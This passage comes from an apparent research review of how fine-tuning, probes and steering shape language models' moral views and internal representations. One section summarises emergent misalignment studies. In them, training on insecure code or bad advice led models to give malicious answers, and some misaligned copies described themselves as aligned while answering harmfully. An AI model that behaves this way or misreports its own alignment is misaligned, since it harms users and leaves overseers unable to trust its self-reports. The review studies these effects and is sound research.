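Training improved safety but did not raise moral agreement in general. Averaged over the four copies trained on harassment, agreement rose by 5 points for deontology and fell by 5 or 6 for each of the other views. Del Pinal and colleagues rightly reject the explanation that training only made the model a generically good assistant, at least for these two constitutions, because the consequentialist and deontological copies should then have given similar replies. The results fit a shared moral signal with theory-specific parts, but they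 also fit a shared habit of refusing combined with different ways of wording replies.

### Choosing among characters

Del Pinal and colleagues favour the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out in *The Persona Selection Model* to describe Anthropic's assistants and similar ones. According to this account, a language model first learns to imitate the many kinds of people and fictional characters in its pretraining text. Later training picks out and refines one character, the Assistant. Training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request, including in situations that the examples never covered.

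Marks and colleagues compare this process to updating on evidence. For a Kantian and a consequentialist character, the comparison can be written as

odds after training = odds before × ∏ P(*y_i* | *x_i*, Kantian) / P(*y_i* | *x_i*, consequentialist),

where *x_i* is a request and *y_i* is the answer in the training data. Both characters would refuse to help ruin a co-worker's reputation, so a bare refusal hardly changes the odds between them. It does make both more likely than a character who would list 35 tactics. A refusal that appeals to inviolable dignity also favours the Kantian. If every such answer were just twice as likely to come from the Kantian, ten of them would multiply the odds by 1,024. The account can thus explain both the shared gain in safety and the differences in professed views. Marks and colleagues consider the literal version of the comparison somewhat too strong, and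 they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona selection model covers.

The best-known evidence for it is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that after 6,000 training examples, the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. When the team presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. On the persona account, this is because secretly inserting flaws suggests a malicious programmer, while supplying them to a teacher does not.

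Studies of activations give the account some support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, and Marks and colleagues note that it also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Strengthening or weakening this feature makes misaligned answers more or less common. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces similar features in four open models to stories about villains and domination. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still be used to steer the finished assistant.

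Nadaf ran a more direct test on a model with 14 billion parameters. He found a small set of directions that distinguish reckless from cautious speakers and removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. But removing the chosen directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice, which may be why the misaligned answers disappeared.

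*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* attributes the spread to how training works. Models can learn to behave badly on one topic alone, but behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution, so the broad change could occur simply because it is easier to learn. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, found that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play different characters. They asked GPT-4o to fill in a moral questionnaire in the role of 100 different people. The share of answers at the ends of the scale rose from 19% to 73% after training on insecure code, but it also rose to 48% after training on secure code, so some shifts on a questionnaire can evidently come from fine-tuning itself.

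The original effect is also less reliable than it first appeared. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping the training early usually prevented it. In Nadaf's smaller model, the insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than the educational version. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models seemed to recover after seeing a few good examples, but attributes most of this apparent recovery to the examples' length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the cause of the spread is still disputed, partly because researchers have supported each explanation with different models, data and training methods.

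In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that a model has a default character that influences all its more specific roles. They trained 120 models under different system prompts, which are standing instructions placed before a conversation. The closer a prompt's activations were to those of the default character, the more widely the trained behaviour spread, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models they used. If moral training works the same way, a model that learns Kantian answers while playing a Prussian philosopher should show most of its Kantian views only in that role. If it learns the same answers while acting as an ordinary assistant, its views should change much more widely.

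### How much of this is vocabulary?

The copies were not trained on the constitutions themselves, but the revised answers they were trained on contained phrases from them. One such phrase, people's "inviolable moral standing", is in the deontological constitution, and the copy trained on deontological answers about harassment used it when endorsing a statement about duty. The corresponding consequentialist copy introduced its reasons with "From a consequentialist perspective". The claim in the deontological answer about the co-worker that rightness does not depend on good outcomes is also close to a test statement about duties "that must always be upheld, regardless of the consequences", although Del Pinal and colleagues stress that the training included nothing like the test statements.

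A subordinate copy endorsed the same statement about duty, but explained that it was there to fulfil the "duties and obligations assigned to me". This describes obedience, which a Kantian would not accept as a substitute for moral duty, but Claude counted the answer as agreement with deontology. This may partly explain why the subordinate copy trained on harassment scored 79% on deontology.

Vocabulary probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The deontological copies trained on narrow data agreed with deontology on about 95% of the statements, so they must have rejected most of the opposing ones, which takes more than repeating a phrase. Separate scores for the supporting and opposing statements would show this more clearly. A stronger test would be to rewrite the training answers in plain language, keeping each theory's reason but removing its characteristic terms. Another would be to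 put those terms into answers about cooking or travel. If training on the cooking or travel answers raised agreement with deontology just as much, the reasons for refusing would have contributed little to the increase.

The judging may also have exaggerated the differences. A consequentialist copy said "Yes" to a statement about developing virtues such as courage and patience, explaining that good character leads to good outcomes. Claude marked this as not agreeing with virtue ethics. A deontological copy also said yes, citing the priority of duty, but Claude marked that as agreement. The first decision makes sense if the judge counts a copy's reasons, while the second makes sense if only the verdict counts. Applying one standard to both could change how far the consequentialist copies seem to have moved from virtue ethics.

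All twelve copies come from the same small model. A larger one might show clearer differences between the theories, or 500 examples might be too few to change its existing habits. The safety examples also cover only harmful requests, which the theories agree the assistant should refuse, so they didn't teach the copies what to do when duty and good outcomes conflict. The test statements don't require that decision either. Like the prompts in *MoralReason*, they name no theory to reason from, so they show only the views a copy expresses by default.

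A model's behavior can also differ from what it professes. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned copies of a 32-billion-parameter model on six kinds of harmful data. They then asked each copy whether it was more like an aligned AI system or a misaligned one. The copies trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice always chose the aligned one, although they gave at least one harmful answer in ten tries to 65%, 97% and 92% of the test questions, respectively. Similarly, a copy that endorses nearly every deontological statement might still advise the householder to lie.

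## Does a probe trained on one theory work on another?

A model's stated views depend on its habits of wording as well as on how it represents right and wrong. Probes examine the representation more directly. If a probe fitted to a model's activations on deontology questions also predicts the right answers to virtue questions, the model probably processes the two kinds of question in partly the same way, and training that changes how it handles one could change how it handles the other. Xu and colleagues tested probes on every pairing of the five ETHICS tasks in six open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Only some probes worked on other tasks, and the team concluded that the models do not compress ethics into a single good-or-bad dimension. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the tasks pose different kinds of question and a probe can fail on a new task for reasons unrelated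 to morality.

### From activations to a matrix entry

For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the entry for deontology and virtue ethics is 0.67, the share of virtue items whose labels were correctly predicted by a probe trained on deontology. To get this figure, Xu and colleagues put each deontology item into a template that asks for answer (A) or (B), ran the model on it, and recorded the activations *h* in layer 52 of 80 at the last token, the final word or piece of a word in the prompt. They then fitted a logistic probe, σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), to the deontology labels. Keeping *w* and *b* fixed, they applied the probe to the model's activations on virtue items, which had their own template.

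Repeating this for every pair gives a five-by-five matrix for each model. Layer 52 is 65% of the way through Llama. The team chose this depth partly because probes transferred best there in every model, so the matrix shows transfer near its peak.

When tested on the theory they were trained on, the Llama probes reached about 95% accuracy for virtue ethics and 84% for utilitarianism. Probes did much worse on other theories. The paper's main example of partial success is the deontology probe, which scored 0.67 on virtue items. The commonsense probe scored 0.51 on justice items, about the same as guessing.

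The prompts never name a theory because Xu and colleagues wanted to study patterns the model had absorbed in training. They argue that telling the model to use deontology would instead have tested how well it follows instructions. A "deontology probe" therefore predicts the answers to one ETHICS task, whether or not the model reaches them by deontological reasoning. The table shows what each probe had to predict. Its last column is an analysis of the tasks that does not come from the paper.

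| Task | Question in the prompt | What the probe predicts | Would a good-or-bad signal be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | "Should this scenario occur?" | Whether the excuse or duty is reasonable | Sometimes |
| Utilitarianism | "Which is preferable?" | Whether the more pleasant scenario comes first | No |
| Virtue ethics | "Does this behavior reflect this trait?" | Whether the trait fits | No |
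| Justice | "Is this scenario just?" | Whether the treatment or claim is reasonable | Often |
| Commonsense | "Is this morally acceptable?" | Whether the act is acceptable | Yes |

### Uneven transfer from a single signal

Xu and colleagues predicted that a single good-or-bad dimension would produce uniform transfer. The virtue task undermines this prediction because "dishonest" can be the right answer about a bad act, and the utilitarian task undermines it more clearly. Each utilitarian prompt contains two scenarios in random order, and the label records only which position holds the better one. Suppose a model's only moral signal is how good the contents of a prompt are overall. A prompt about two missed trains, one followed by a five-minute wait and the other by a three-hour wait, is equally good overall in either order, but swapping the scenarios reverses the label. A commonsense probe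 that read this signal perfectly would therefore score 50% on utilitarianism.

Even where two tasks ask similar questions, their templates can spoil the transfer. Imagine that the activations on task *i* are the sum of a part *t_i*, which depends on the template, and a moral part that is the same on every task. A probe fitted on task *i* then gives an item from task *j* the score it would have had on task *i*, plus a constant:

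*w*·(*t_j* − *t_i*).

In an invented example, a commonsense probe gives acceptable acts a score of +2 and unacceptable acts −2, which σ converts to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. If the justice template adds 5 to every score, just items get +7 and unjust items +3, or probabilities of 0.999 and 0.95. The probe now classifies every item as acceptable, so its accuracy on a balanced test set is 50%, while its average confidence is about 98%. It still ranks every just item above every unjust one, so the moral signal has transferred perfectly and only the cut-off is wrong.

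This could explain what Xu and colleagues call their sharpest finding, that probes stayed highly confident even when they failed. The gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 0.4 on some transfers, as it would for a probe that was 95% confident but right only 51% of the time. They infer that the tasks share enough features inside the model to produce confident wrong predictions. But a logistic probe's confidence depends only on how far an item lies from its decision boundary, so it doesn't fall just because the item is unlike the probe's training data. The team acknowledges that the probes' overconfidence may not reflect the model's own uncertainty.

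Template shifts can also make transfer asymmetric. The shift from *j* to *i* is *w_j*·(*t_i* − *t_j*), which usually differs in size from the shift from *i* to *j* because it uses a different probe. Refitting *b* on a few items from the new task would correct the cut-off. A ranking measure would not depend on the cut-off, but Xu and colleagues report plain accuracy.

For the virtue task, accuracy is also hard to interpret because answering no every time is right on about 80% of the original ETHICS items. The team does not report what share of its virtue items had the answer yes. If it kept the original proportions, the deontology probe's 0.67 was worse than always answering no, and a probe that predicted no at random on 78% of items would have done equally well:

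0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.22 ≈ 0.67.

An accuracy of 0.67 is 17 percentage points above chance if the test set was balanced. If it wasn't, 0.67 could be no better than chance, and the main example of successful transfer might not show any transfer.

The same uncertainty affects the comparison between 95% accuracy on virtue ethics and 84% on utilitarianism. Xu and colleagues suggest that Llama encodes patterns of character more readily than judgments about outcomes. With the original proportions, however, the virtue probe would have made 75% fewer errors than always answering no, and the utilitarian probe made 68% fewer than guessing. Most of the difference in accuracy would then come from the different baselines.

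### What else the probes may have read

The model also produces its answer from the last token, so the activations there may already encode the letter it will output. For utilitarianism, label 1 means that the better scenario is in position A, so the label is equivalent to the letter. Randomising the order prevents a probe from succeeding by always predicting A, but the probe could still read the letter the model is about to output.

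Xu and colleagues do not state how yes and no corresponded to letters on the other four tasks. If A always meant yes, a probe that read only the model's upcoming answer letter could do well on all four and should transfer between them. The commonsense probe's failure on justice counts against this, and so does the decline in transfer after 65% depth, since the upcoming letter should become easier to read in later layers. If the letters were random, reading them could not have helped on these four tasks, so a utilitarian probe that read only letters would have scored 50%, but Xu and colleagues report moderate transfer for the utilitarian probe. Letter-reading may therefore have contributed to some entries, especially those involving utilitarianism, but it probably does not explain the whole matrix.

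Swapping the answer letters on half the items would show directly whether a probe's predictions follow the moral answer or the letter. Comparing each probe's accuracy with the model's own would also help, because a probe that detects only the letter the model is about to output cannot be much more accurate than the model.

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues ran two checks that weakened their case. They reworded test scenarios without changing the meaning, and the probes' predictions for the original and reworded versions correlated poorly. They also added the probes' directions to the activations while the model answered. This changed how often the model answered A rather than B but did not make its ethical answers more accurate, as would happen if the directions carried information about letters. However, a strong enough push in many other directions might also change which letter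 the model picks.

The team accepts that the probes depend partly on the benchmark's wording but maintains that uneven transfer is still a robust description of the results. It also argues that probes relying on surface cues would have transferred uniformly, but that holds only for cues that every task shares. A deontology probe could learn phrases typical of poor excuses, which would help it classify other excuses but not descriptions of character. Such cues would produce uneven transfer even if the model had no moral representation.

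### Six models, several patterns

The task pairs with the weakest transfer varied by model. In Alibaba's two Qwen models, transfer was weak between virtue ethics and the other tasks, and the pattern was almost identical at 7 and 72 billion parameters. In Mistral-7B, probes trained on other tasks did little better than chance on virtue items, while virtue probes had moderate success on the other tasks. In Google's Gemma-3-4B, which had no instruction training, the commonsense probe failed severely on virtue ethics, although the model's probes reached 80–90% on their own tasks. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, the commonsense probe failed on every other task.

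Only the virtue items ask whether a word fits a behaviour, so their isolation in several models may be due more to the type of question than to the theory. Xu and colleagues suggest that Chinese training data may have led DeepSeek to represent common sense differently. The Qwen models, also from China, do not show the same pattern, which makes this explanation less convincing.

Mismatched labels could also lower the accuracy of commonsense probes on the justice task. ETHICS uses 1 for an unacceptable act in the commonsense task but for a reasonable claim in the justice task, and the paper does not mention reversing either set. If both sets kept their original labels, a probe that had found a perfect shared signal would get nearly every justice item wrong, and one that mixed this signal with other cues could score near 50%. This possibility would be easy to check, because accuracy well below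 50% would indicate a reversed signal rather than a missing one.

Xu and colleagues warn that, because the tasks overlap, strengthening a model's sense of justice through training might damage features it needs for deontology. They did not fine-tune any model to test this, and probe accuracy measures overlap only indirectly. Studies that look for a shared endorsement subspace compare the directions themselves, which avoids some of the problems with cut-offs and class proportions.

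### When two probes disagree

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model answers less consistently when its probes disagree. For each scenario, they took the deontology probe's probability *p_d* and the utilitarian probe's probability *p_u*, this time at 90% depth, and calculated a conflict score:

*C* = |*p_d* − *p_u*| · min(*c_d*, *c_u*), with *c* = 2|*p* − 0.5|.

Here *c* is a probe's confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.45 give only 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045, because the second probe is almost undecided.

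The team picked scenarios from the highest and lowest quarters of this score and had the model answer each one ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. They measured inconsistency as the entropy of its answers, which is 0 if all ten agree and 1 if they split evenly. Conflict and inconsistency were correlated in all three models for which the paper gives results.

| Model | Scenarios | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
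|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

At correlations of this size, conflict accounts for 8–13% of the variation in entropy. The share is probably lower for scenarios in general, since leaving out the middle half of a range tends to strengthen a correlation. Xu and colleagues add that hard or ambiguous scenarios could cause both the disagreement and the inconsistent answers, and they did not control for difficulty.

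The number of scenarios removed is another concern. The team started with 200 for each model and kept 62 for Mistral and Llama after removing those without valid choices. But it reports that fewer than 5% of answers lacked a clear choice. That is fewer than 100 of the 2,000 answers per model, too few on their own to account for all 138 removals.

The utilitarian labels cause a more basic problem, which Xu and colleagues do not discuss. *p_u* is the probability that the first of two scenarios is better, not the probability that an act is right. Swapping the scenarios could change it from 0.9 to 0.1. If the deontology probe stayed at 0.9, the conflict score would rise from 0 to 0.64 even though the moral content was the same. On an item with only one scenario, the utilitarian probe has nothing to compare. A high score therefore does not show that the theories conflict on an item, as they do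 on the householder's lie.

The score is fairly repeatable. When the team retrained the Llama probes on five resampled datasets, the scores correlated at about 0.76. Nearly half of Llama's scenarios scored zero, and the team suggests that heavy alignment training may have partly merged the two theories into a simpler distinction between acceptable and unacceptable. But given what the two probabilities mean, agreement between the probes is weak evidence for a merger.

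### Switching theories in the middle of an argument

A model can also draw on several theories within one answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tracked this in GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They gave each model 1,200 scenarios, a third of them from ETHICS, and asked it to reason in four steps. For each step, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points among five theories. The theories included contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject.

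In one ETHICS item, someone is asked to pick up the towels on the bathroom floor and objects that there aren't any. GPT-5's reasoning received these points, with the highest-scoring theory in bold.

| Step | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Contractualism | Contractarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Key moral issue | **35** | 20 | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| 2. Intentions and context | 25 | **30** | 20 | 15 | 10 |
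| 3. Multiple perspectives | 20 | 15 | 20 | **35** | 10 |
| 4. Final judgment | **30** | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

The leading theory changes three times here, although the second and fourth steps differ by only five points on each of two theories. Across all scenarios, the leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55.4–57.7% of the time, depending on the model, and only 16.4–17.8% of answers kept the same one throughout. Choosing a leader at random from the five theories would produce a change 80% of the time and a single leader in 0.8% of answers, so the models were far more consistent than chance. The leader typically received only about 35 points, so many switches are small changes of emphasis within a mixture of theories.

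The prompt probably caused some of the switching. All three models gave utilitarianism the most points at step 3, which asks for "multiple perspectives", and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may invite a comparison of costs and benefits. The task also mattered. At the final step, every model most often scored deontology highest on deontology items and virtue ethics highest on virtue items. On utilitarian items, Llama and Qwen most often scored utilitarianism highest, but GPT-5 most often scored deontology highest. An ETHICS question can thus lead a model to use a theory's language without naming the theory, which may contribute to the differences between probes.

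The points are uncertain. Three human annotators also divided points among the theories, and their scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with GPT-OSS's. This is weak evidence that people and the model agreed on the leading theory, because giving every theory 20 points would produce a similarity of 0.90 with the first row of the table.

GPT-OSS's ratings also seem to differ from the human annotators' on whether the switches were justified. The annotators called them justified in 94.4% of 90 judgments, while GPT-OSS's average score for justified switching was about 0.19 out of 1. Answers without any switches automatically got 1, and answers with switches contributed only about 0.01–0.03 of that 0.19.

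When Huang and colleagues told the models to use one theory, the models mostly did. The requested theory was the leading one in about 96–98% of steps for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and in 81–83% for contractualism and contractarianism. Switching between theories is therefore largely a default behavior, and a model can produce reasoning that at least sounds like a single theory when asked.

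Keeping to one theory did not make the answers more accurate. In an experiment with six OpenAI models and 100 scenarios, models using structured reasoning were 60.8% accurate when they could choose any theory and 53.4% accurate when the prompt fixed one. Without the structure, accuracy was 53.8% with a free choice and 54.0% with a fixed theory. Huang and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to the organised mixing of theories. But the fixed-theory results average over all five theories, and the datasets' answers reflect common moral opinion, so a model could lose points by correctly applying a theory that conflicts with that opinion.

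### Locating the theory in use

Huang and colleagues then fitted probes to predict the five-way division of points from the activations at each step:

*ŷ* = softmax(*Wh* + *b*).

The team measured error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ *y_k* ln(*y_k* / *ŷ_k*), where *y_k* is theory *k*'s actual share of the points and *ŷ_k* is its predicted share. The divergence is zero for a perfect prediction.

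| Prediction | Error for Llama | Error for Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for all five theories | 0.199 | 0.189 |
| Average shares for that reasoning step | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Best probe | 0.123 | 0.137 |

The probes beat the step averages by 22.2% for Llama and 16.8% for Qwen. Knowing which step the model was on accounted for roughly half of the total improvement over equal shares. The best probe was 78% of the way through Llama and 21% of the way through Qwen. These locations are less precise than they seem, because probes at 26 layers in Llama and 14 in Qwen did nearly as well, and fitting failed at 23 of Qwen's layers. A probe could also succeed by detecting words such as "duty" or "consequences" in the reasoning, so the best layer may not be where the model selects a theory.

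Probes trained on one model and applied to the other had an error of 0.182 in both directions, worse than the step averages. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that model-specific components dominate. But there is no reason to expect the same position in two separately trained models' activations to mean the same thing. Even if both models represented the theories in the same arrangement, a probe trained on one could fail on the other unless someone first aligned their activations.

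The latest version of the paper also corrects its measure of consistent reasoning. An error had given full marks for stability to 1,987 of the 3,596 answers even though their leading theory had changed. The fix lowered the average consistency score from 0.460 to 0.388. The paper also corrects the set of texts that GPT-OSS rated for coherence, some of which mixed two models' reasoning or came from the wrong model. After these were removed, the correlation between the consistency score and GPT-OSS's ratings rose from 0.715 to 0.961. This correlation is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning, because GPT-OSS had seen the theory labels and been told to mark down switches. Human annotators, who did not see the labels for each step, gave average coherence ratings of 81.2 to answers with one leading theory, 81.3 to those that switched and returned, and 81.2 to those that switched constantly.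 They may have used the scale too coarsely to show a difference, since 35 of their 90 ratings were exactly 80.

The revision also weakens the paper's claim that steering could reduce switches by up to 6.7% in Llama and 8.9% in Qwen, presenting these figures as optimistic estimates. The team obtained them by adding a vector to stored activations and rerunning the probes, without having the models write new reasoning. The figures come from only 30 answers per layer, and the 6.7% corresponds to two changes of leading theory. A reduction in switching also would not show that the model had moved towards any particular theory. Showing that would require a test with competing targets.

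## Do the theories share a direction for good and bad?

Xu and colleagues found uneven transfer between probes, which is hard to interpret. A more direct approach is to look for a direction that represents good and bad under every theory.

In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues looked for a direction for good and bad in BERT, an early Google language model. They took BERT's sentence representations of short questions about whether one should do things such as stealing or helping, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of points varies most. The resulting line, which they called the "moral direction", ran roughly from things people should do to things they should not, and an act's position on it predicted how people rated the act. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* as evidence that models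 arrange moral judgments in a way that matches people's sense of right and wrong.

This result doesn't show which moral theory, if any, the direction belongs to. *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work by Schramowski's group as measuring deontological ethics, because it scored acts as right or wrong in themselves. But a utilitarian who thinks that stealing usually does harm would score the acts in much the same way, since a question like "Should I steal?" gives no reasons or consequences that could lead the two theories to different answers.

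### One axis for "good" and "true"

*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* argues for a signal more general than moral valence. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct 175 statements about values, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The model either supported or opposed each statement, or rated it from 0 to 9. They then applied principal component analysis to the activations in each of the model's 48 layers. At layer 28, the main axis accounted for 26.3% of the variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's decisions, while no other axis correlated above 0.3.

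Steering along this axis also changed how the model classified the sentiment of news headlines. It changed the model's choice between "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana". When the model judged whether words were positive or negative, the words' positions on the axis correlated at 0.96 with their positions on a separate axis for pleasantness. For statements about alphabetical order, the correlation with an axis for truth was 0.995. The team named it the Valence-Assent Axis because it seems to represent both what is good and what the model accepts as true. Seven other models had a similar axis.

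These correlations are less striking than they look, because two axes can point in very different directions and still rank the same items identically. Suppose all the activations lie along one horizontal line. An axis tilted 45 degrees upwards and another tilted 45 degrees downwards are at right angles, but the activations' positions on the two axes correlate perfectly. True and false statements could produce nearly the same effect if their activations form two tight clusters, because positions on any two axes that separate the clusters well will correlate. The steering results do not have this weakness.

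A shared axis for verdicts is compatible with separate reasoning for each theory. A model that weighed duties in one place and consequences in another would still have to answer yes or no. The axis could be the point where these separate kinds of reasoning turn into an answer, and steering there would change the answers to moral and factual questions alike.

However, the axis also affects the reasons a model gives. In one example, the model had to explain its reasoning before answering whether toads are a kind of frog. When the team steered it towards "no", it wrote about the differences between toads and frogs, and when they steered it towards "yes", it wrote about how biologists classify them. Similarly, if fine-tuning on Kant's verdicts pushed the model towards disapproval, it might give utilitarian reasons against the householder's lie, even if nothing in the training concerned consequences.

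A general shift along the axis would also change how many factual claims the model accepts. A study of cross-theory transfer could check for this by adding simple true-or-false questions to its tests. If those answers changed as much as the moral ones, the training would have changed the model's readiness to agree rather than its ethics in particular.

### Distinct directions with interchangeable effects

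*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* is more directly about moral theories. It covers 13 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and six moral systems, including deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each system has its own direction, and all the directions lie in a "shared endorsement subspace", a small part of the activation space that carries the moral signal the models use. Replacing one system's direction with another's can still change the model's judgments, though how well this works depends on the target system.

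A workshop paper by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, *Ethical frameworks in LLMs route through a shared endorsement subspace*, is very probably an earlier or later version of the same work. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* says that it also covers six moral systems and reports directions that substitute for one another through a shared subspace. The match is not certain, because that description gives 11 models instead of 13, but the two papers should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

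It may seem odd that directions can be distinct and also interchangeable. An invented example with two dimensions shows how. Suppose that a model's vector for deontology is *D* = (4, 1) and its vector for utilitarianism is *U* = (4, −1). The first number stands for general approval and the second for the theory. The cosine between the vectors is

(4 × 4 + 1 × (−1)) / (√17 × √17) = 15/17 ≈ 0.88,

so they are about 28 degrees apart. A probe can tell them apart perfectly by the sign of the second number. But they have the part (4, 0) in common, which makes up 16/17, or 94%, of each vector's squared length.

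Whether *D* can replace *U* depends on how the later layers use the two numbers. The table shows how far each vector would move the model towards "acceptable" in two cases.

| What the later layers use | Adding *D* | Adding *U* |
|---|---|---|
| The first number only | +4 | +4 |
| The first number plus three times the second | +7 | +1 |

The two vectors are interchangeable in the first case, even though a probe can distinguish them, but have very different effects in the second. The cosine alone therefore doesn't show whether the theories share a signal that matters, so the substitution experiments are more informative.

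In the same example, if training on deontology moves a case's activations one unit along *D*, it also moves them 0.88 of a unit along *U*. This roughly suggests that most of the change would carry over to the utilitarian answers.

The real directions are probably less tidy than in this example. The workshop version built them from contrasts between moral systems, and subtracting *U* from *D* leaves (0, 2), which has no shared part. Directions built this way can act through a common endorsement signal only if some systems carry more of that signal than others. The difference between (5, 1) and (3, −1), for instance, is (2, 2), which still includes some approval. The weight *a_T* in the formula for the three hypotheses would then vary from theory to theory.

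*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* also reports that steering changed the strength of a model's endorsement about as often as it changed which moral system the model emphasised. The models kept reasoning from several systems. Intervening on the shared signal can therefore change a verdict without making a model consistently Kantian or utilitarian.

### When training shapes the shared signal

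According to the same work, the endorsement subspace is already present in base models. Supervised fine-tuning reshapes it, but later training on people's preferences between answers does not have the same effect. The work concludes that developers who want to influence these directions should focus on the examples they choose for supervised fine-tuning.

This is the closest that research on the shared signal comes to testing how training on one theory affects answers under others. If ordinary fine-tuning can reshape a signal shared by six moral systems, fine-tuning on deontological judgments might reshape it too, and so change the model's utilitarian answers. But the data used to turn a base model into an assistant cover many topics, such as cooking and programming, so a few thousand deontological judgments might have a smaller or different effect.

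*Decoded but Unused* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning might connect information a model already has to the answers it gives. The paper compares Gemma-3-4B before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. A probe could read the moral framing of a question from the activations of both versions, but the framing had a causal effect on the model's judgment only in the tuned version. The direction for the framing was also 8.4 times as closely aligned with the direction for the judgment in the tuned version as in the base version.

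If that happens more widely, training on deontology might leave a model's representation of consequences intact but weaken its influence on the answer. A probe would then show no damage even though the model's utilitarian answers had got worse. The evidence comes from one pair of models, and the ratio of 8.4 could look large only because the base model's alignment was close to zero.

### Separating the question from the verdict

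Moral datasets often confound the kind of reasoning a question calls for with its right answer. If most of the questions about rules have the answer "unacceptable", a direction that appears to represent rules may represent only disapproval. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) separates the two with a two-by-two design, in which each question mentions either a rule or consequences and the right answer is either permissive or prohibitive. The table gives invented items in this format.

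| | Permissive: "acceptable" | Prohibitive: "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Rule question | "Given the rule that people should return what they borrow, is it acceptable for Mara to bring back the drill?" | "Given the rule that people should return what they borrow, is it acceptable for Mara to sell the drill?" |
| Consequence question | "Considering the effects on those involved, is it acceptable for Mara to bring back the drill?" | "Considering the effects on those involved, is it acceptable for Mara to sell the drill?" |

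The training set, drawn from ETHICS and two other collections, had 180 items for each combination of question type (rule or consequence) and verdict (permissive or prohibitive), so the type of question didn't help predict the verdict. Shi fitted one probe to tell the question types apart and another to tell the verdicts apart, and took a direction from each.

The table gives the correlations for the three models, each at the layer where the directions were clearest, about 34–47% of the way through.

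| Model | Question direction and question type | Question direction and verdict | Verdict direction and verdict | Between the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

Shi concludes that the two directions are at right angles and that the models do not place the type of reasoning and the verdict on a single scale of strictness. The second conclusion is sound. In a balanced design, no single direction can correlate above 0.71 with both labels, because the squares of the two correlations can't add up to more than 1.

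The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence because it is between items' positions on the two directions and doesn't measure the angle between the directions. The design makes question type and verdict unrelated, so any two probes that track these labels accurately will give nearly unrelated positions. The correlation would therefore be near zero even if the directions were not close to perpendicular.

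These results support a shared signal, although they are usually read as evidence for separate structure. The same direction tracked the verdict on both rule questions and consequence questions. A direction that tracked the verdict only on rule questions could reach a correlation of at most 0.71, and the correlation exceeded 0.85 in all three models. This matches the hypothesis of a shared signal with theory-specific parts, which predicts one direction for good and bad and something else that distinguishes the kinds of reasoning.

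On new items from the same collections, the verdict probe was right every time, while the Qwen model answered only 61% correctly. A small model may encode more than its answers show, but perfect accuracy on moral questions is suspicious, and the probe may have picked up wording that gave away the label. Shi found that simple word counts could identify the type of question, but reports no such test for the verdict.

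### Same act, opposite answers

On most items, a model can find the right verdict from the act alone. For example, selling a borrowed drill is wrong under either question. Shi therefore wrote ten conflict pairs, in which the two questions share a scenario and an act but have opposite answers.

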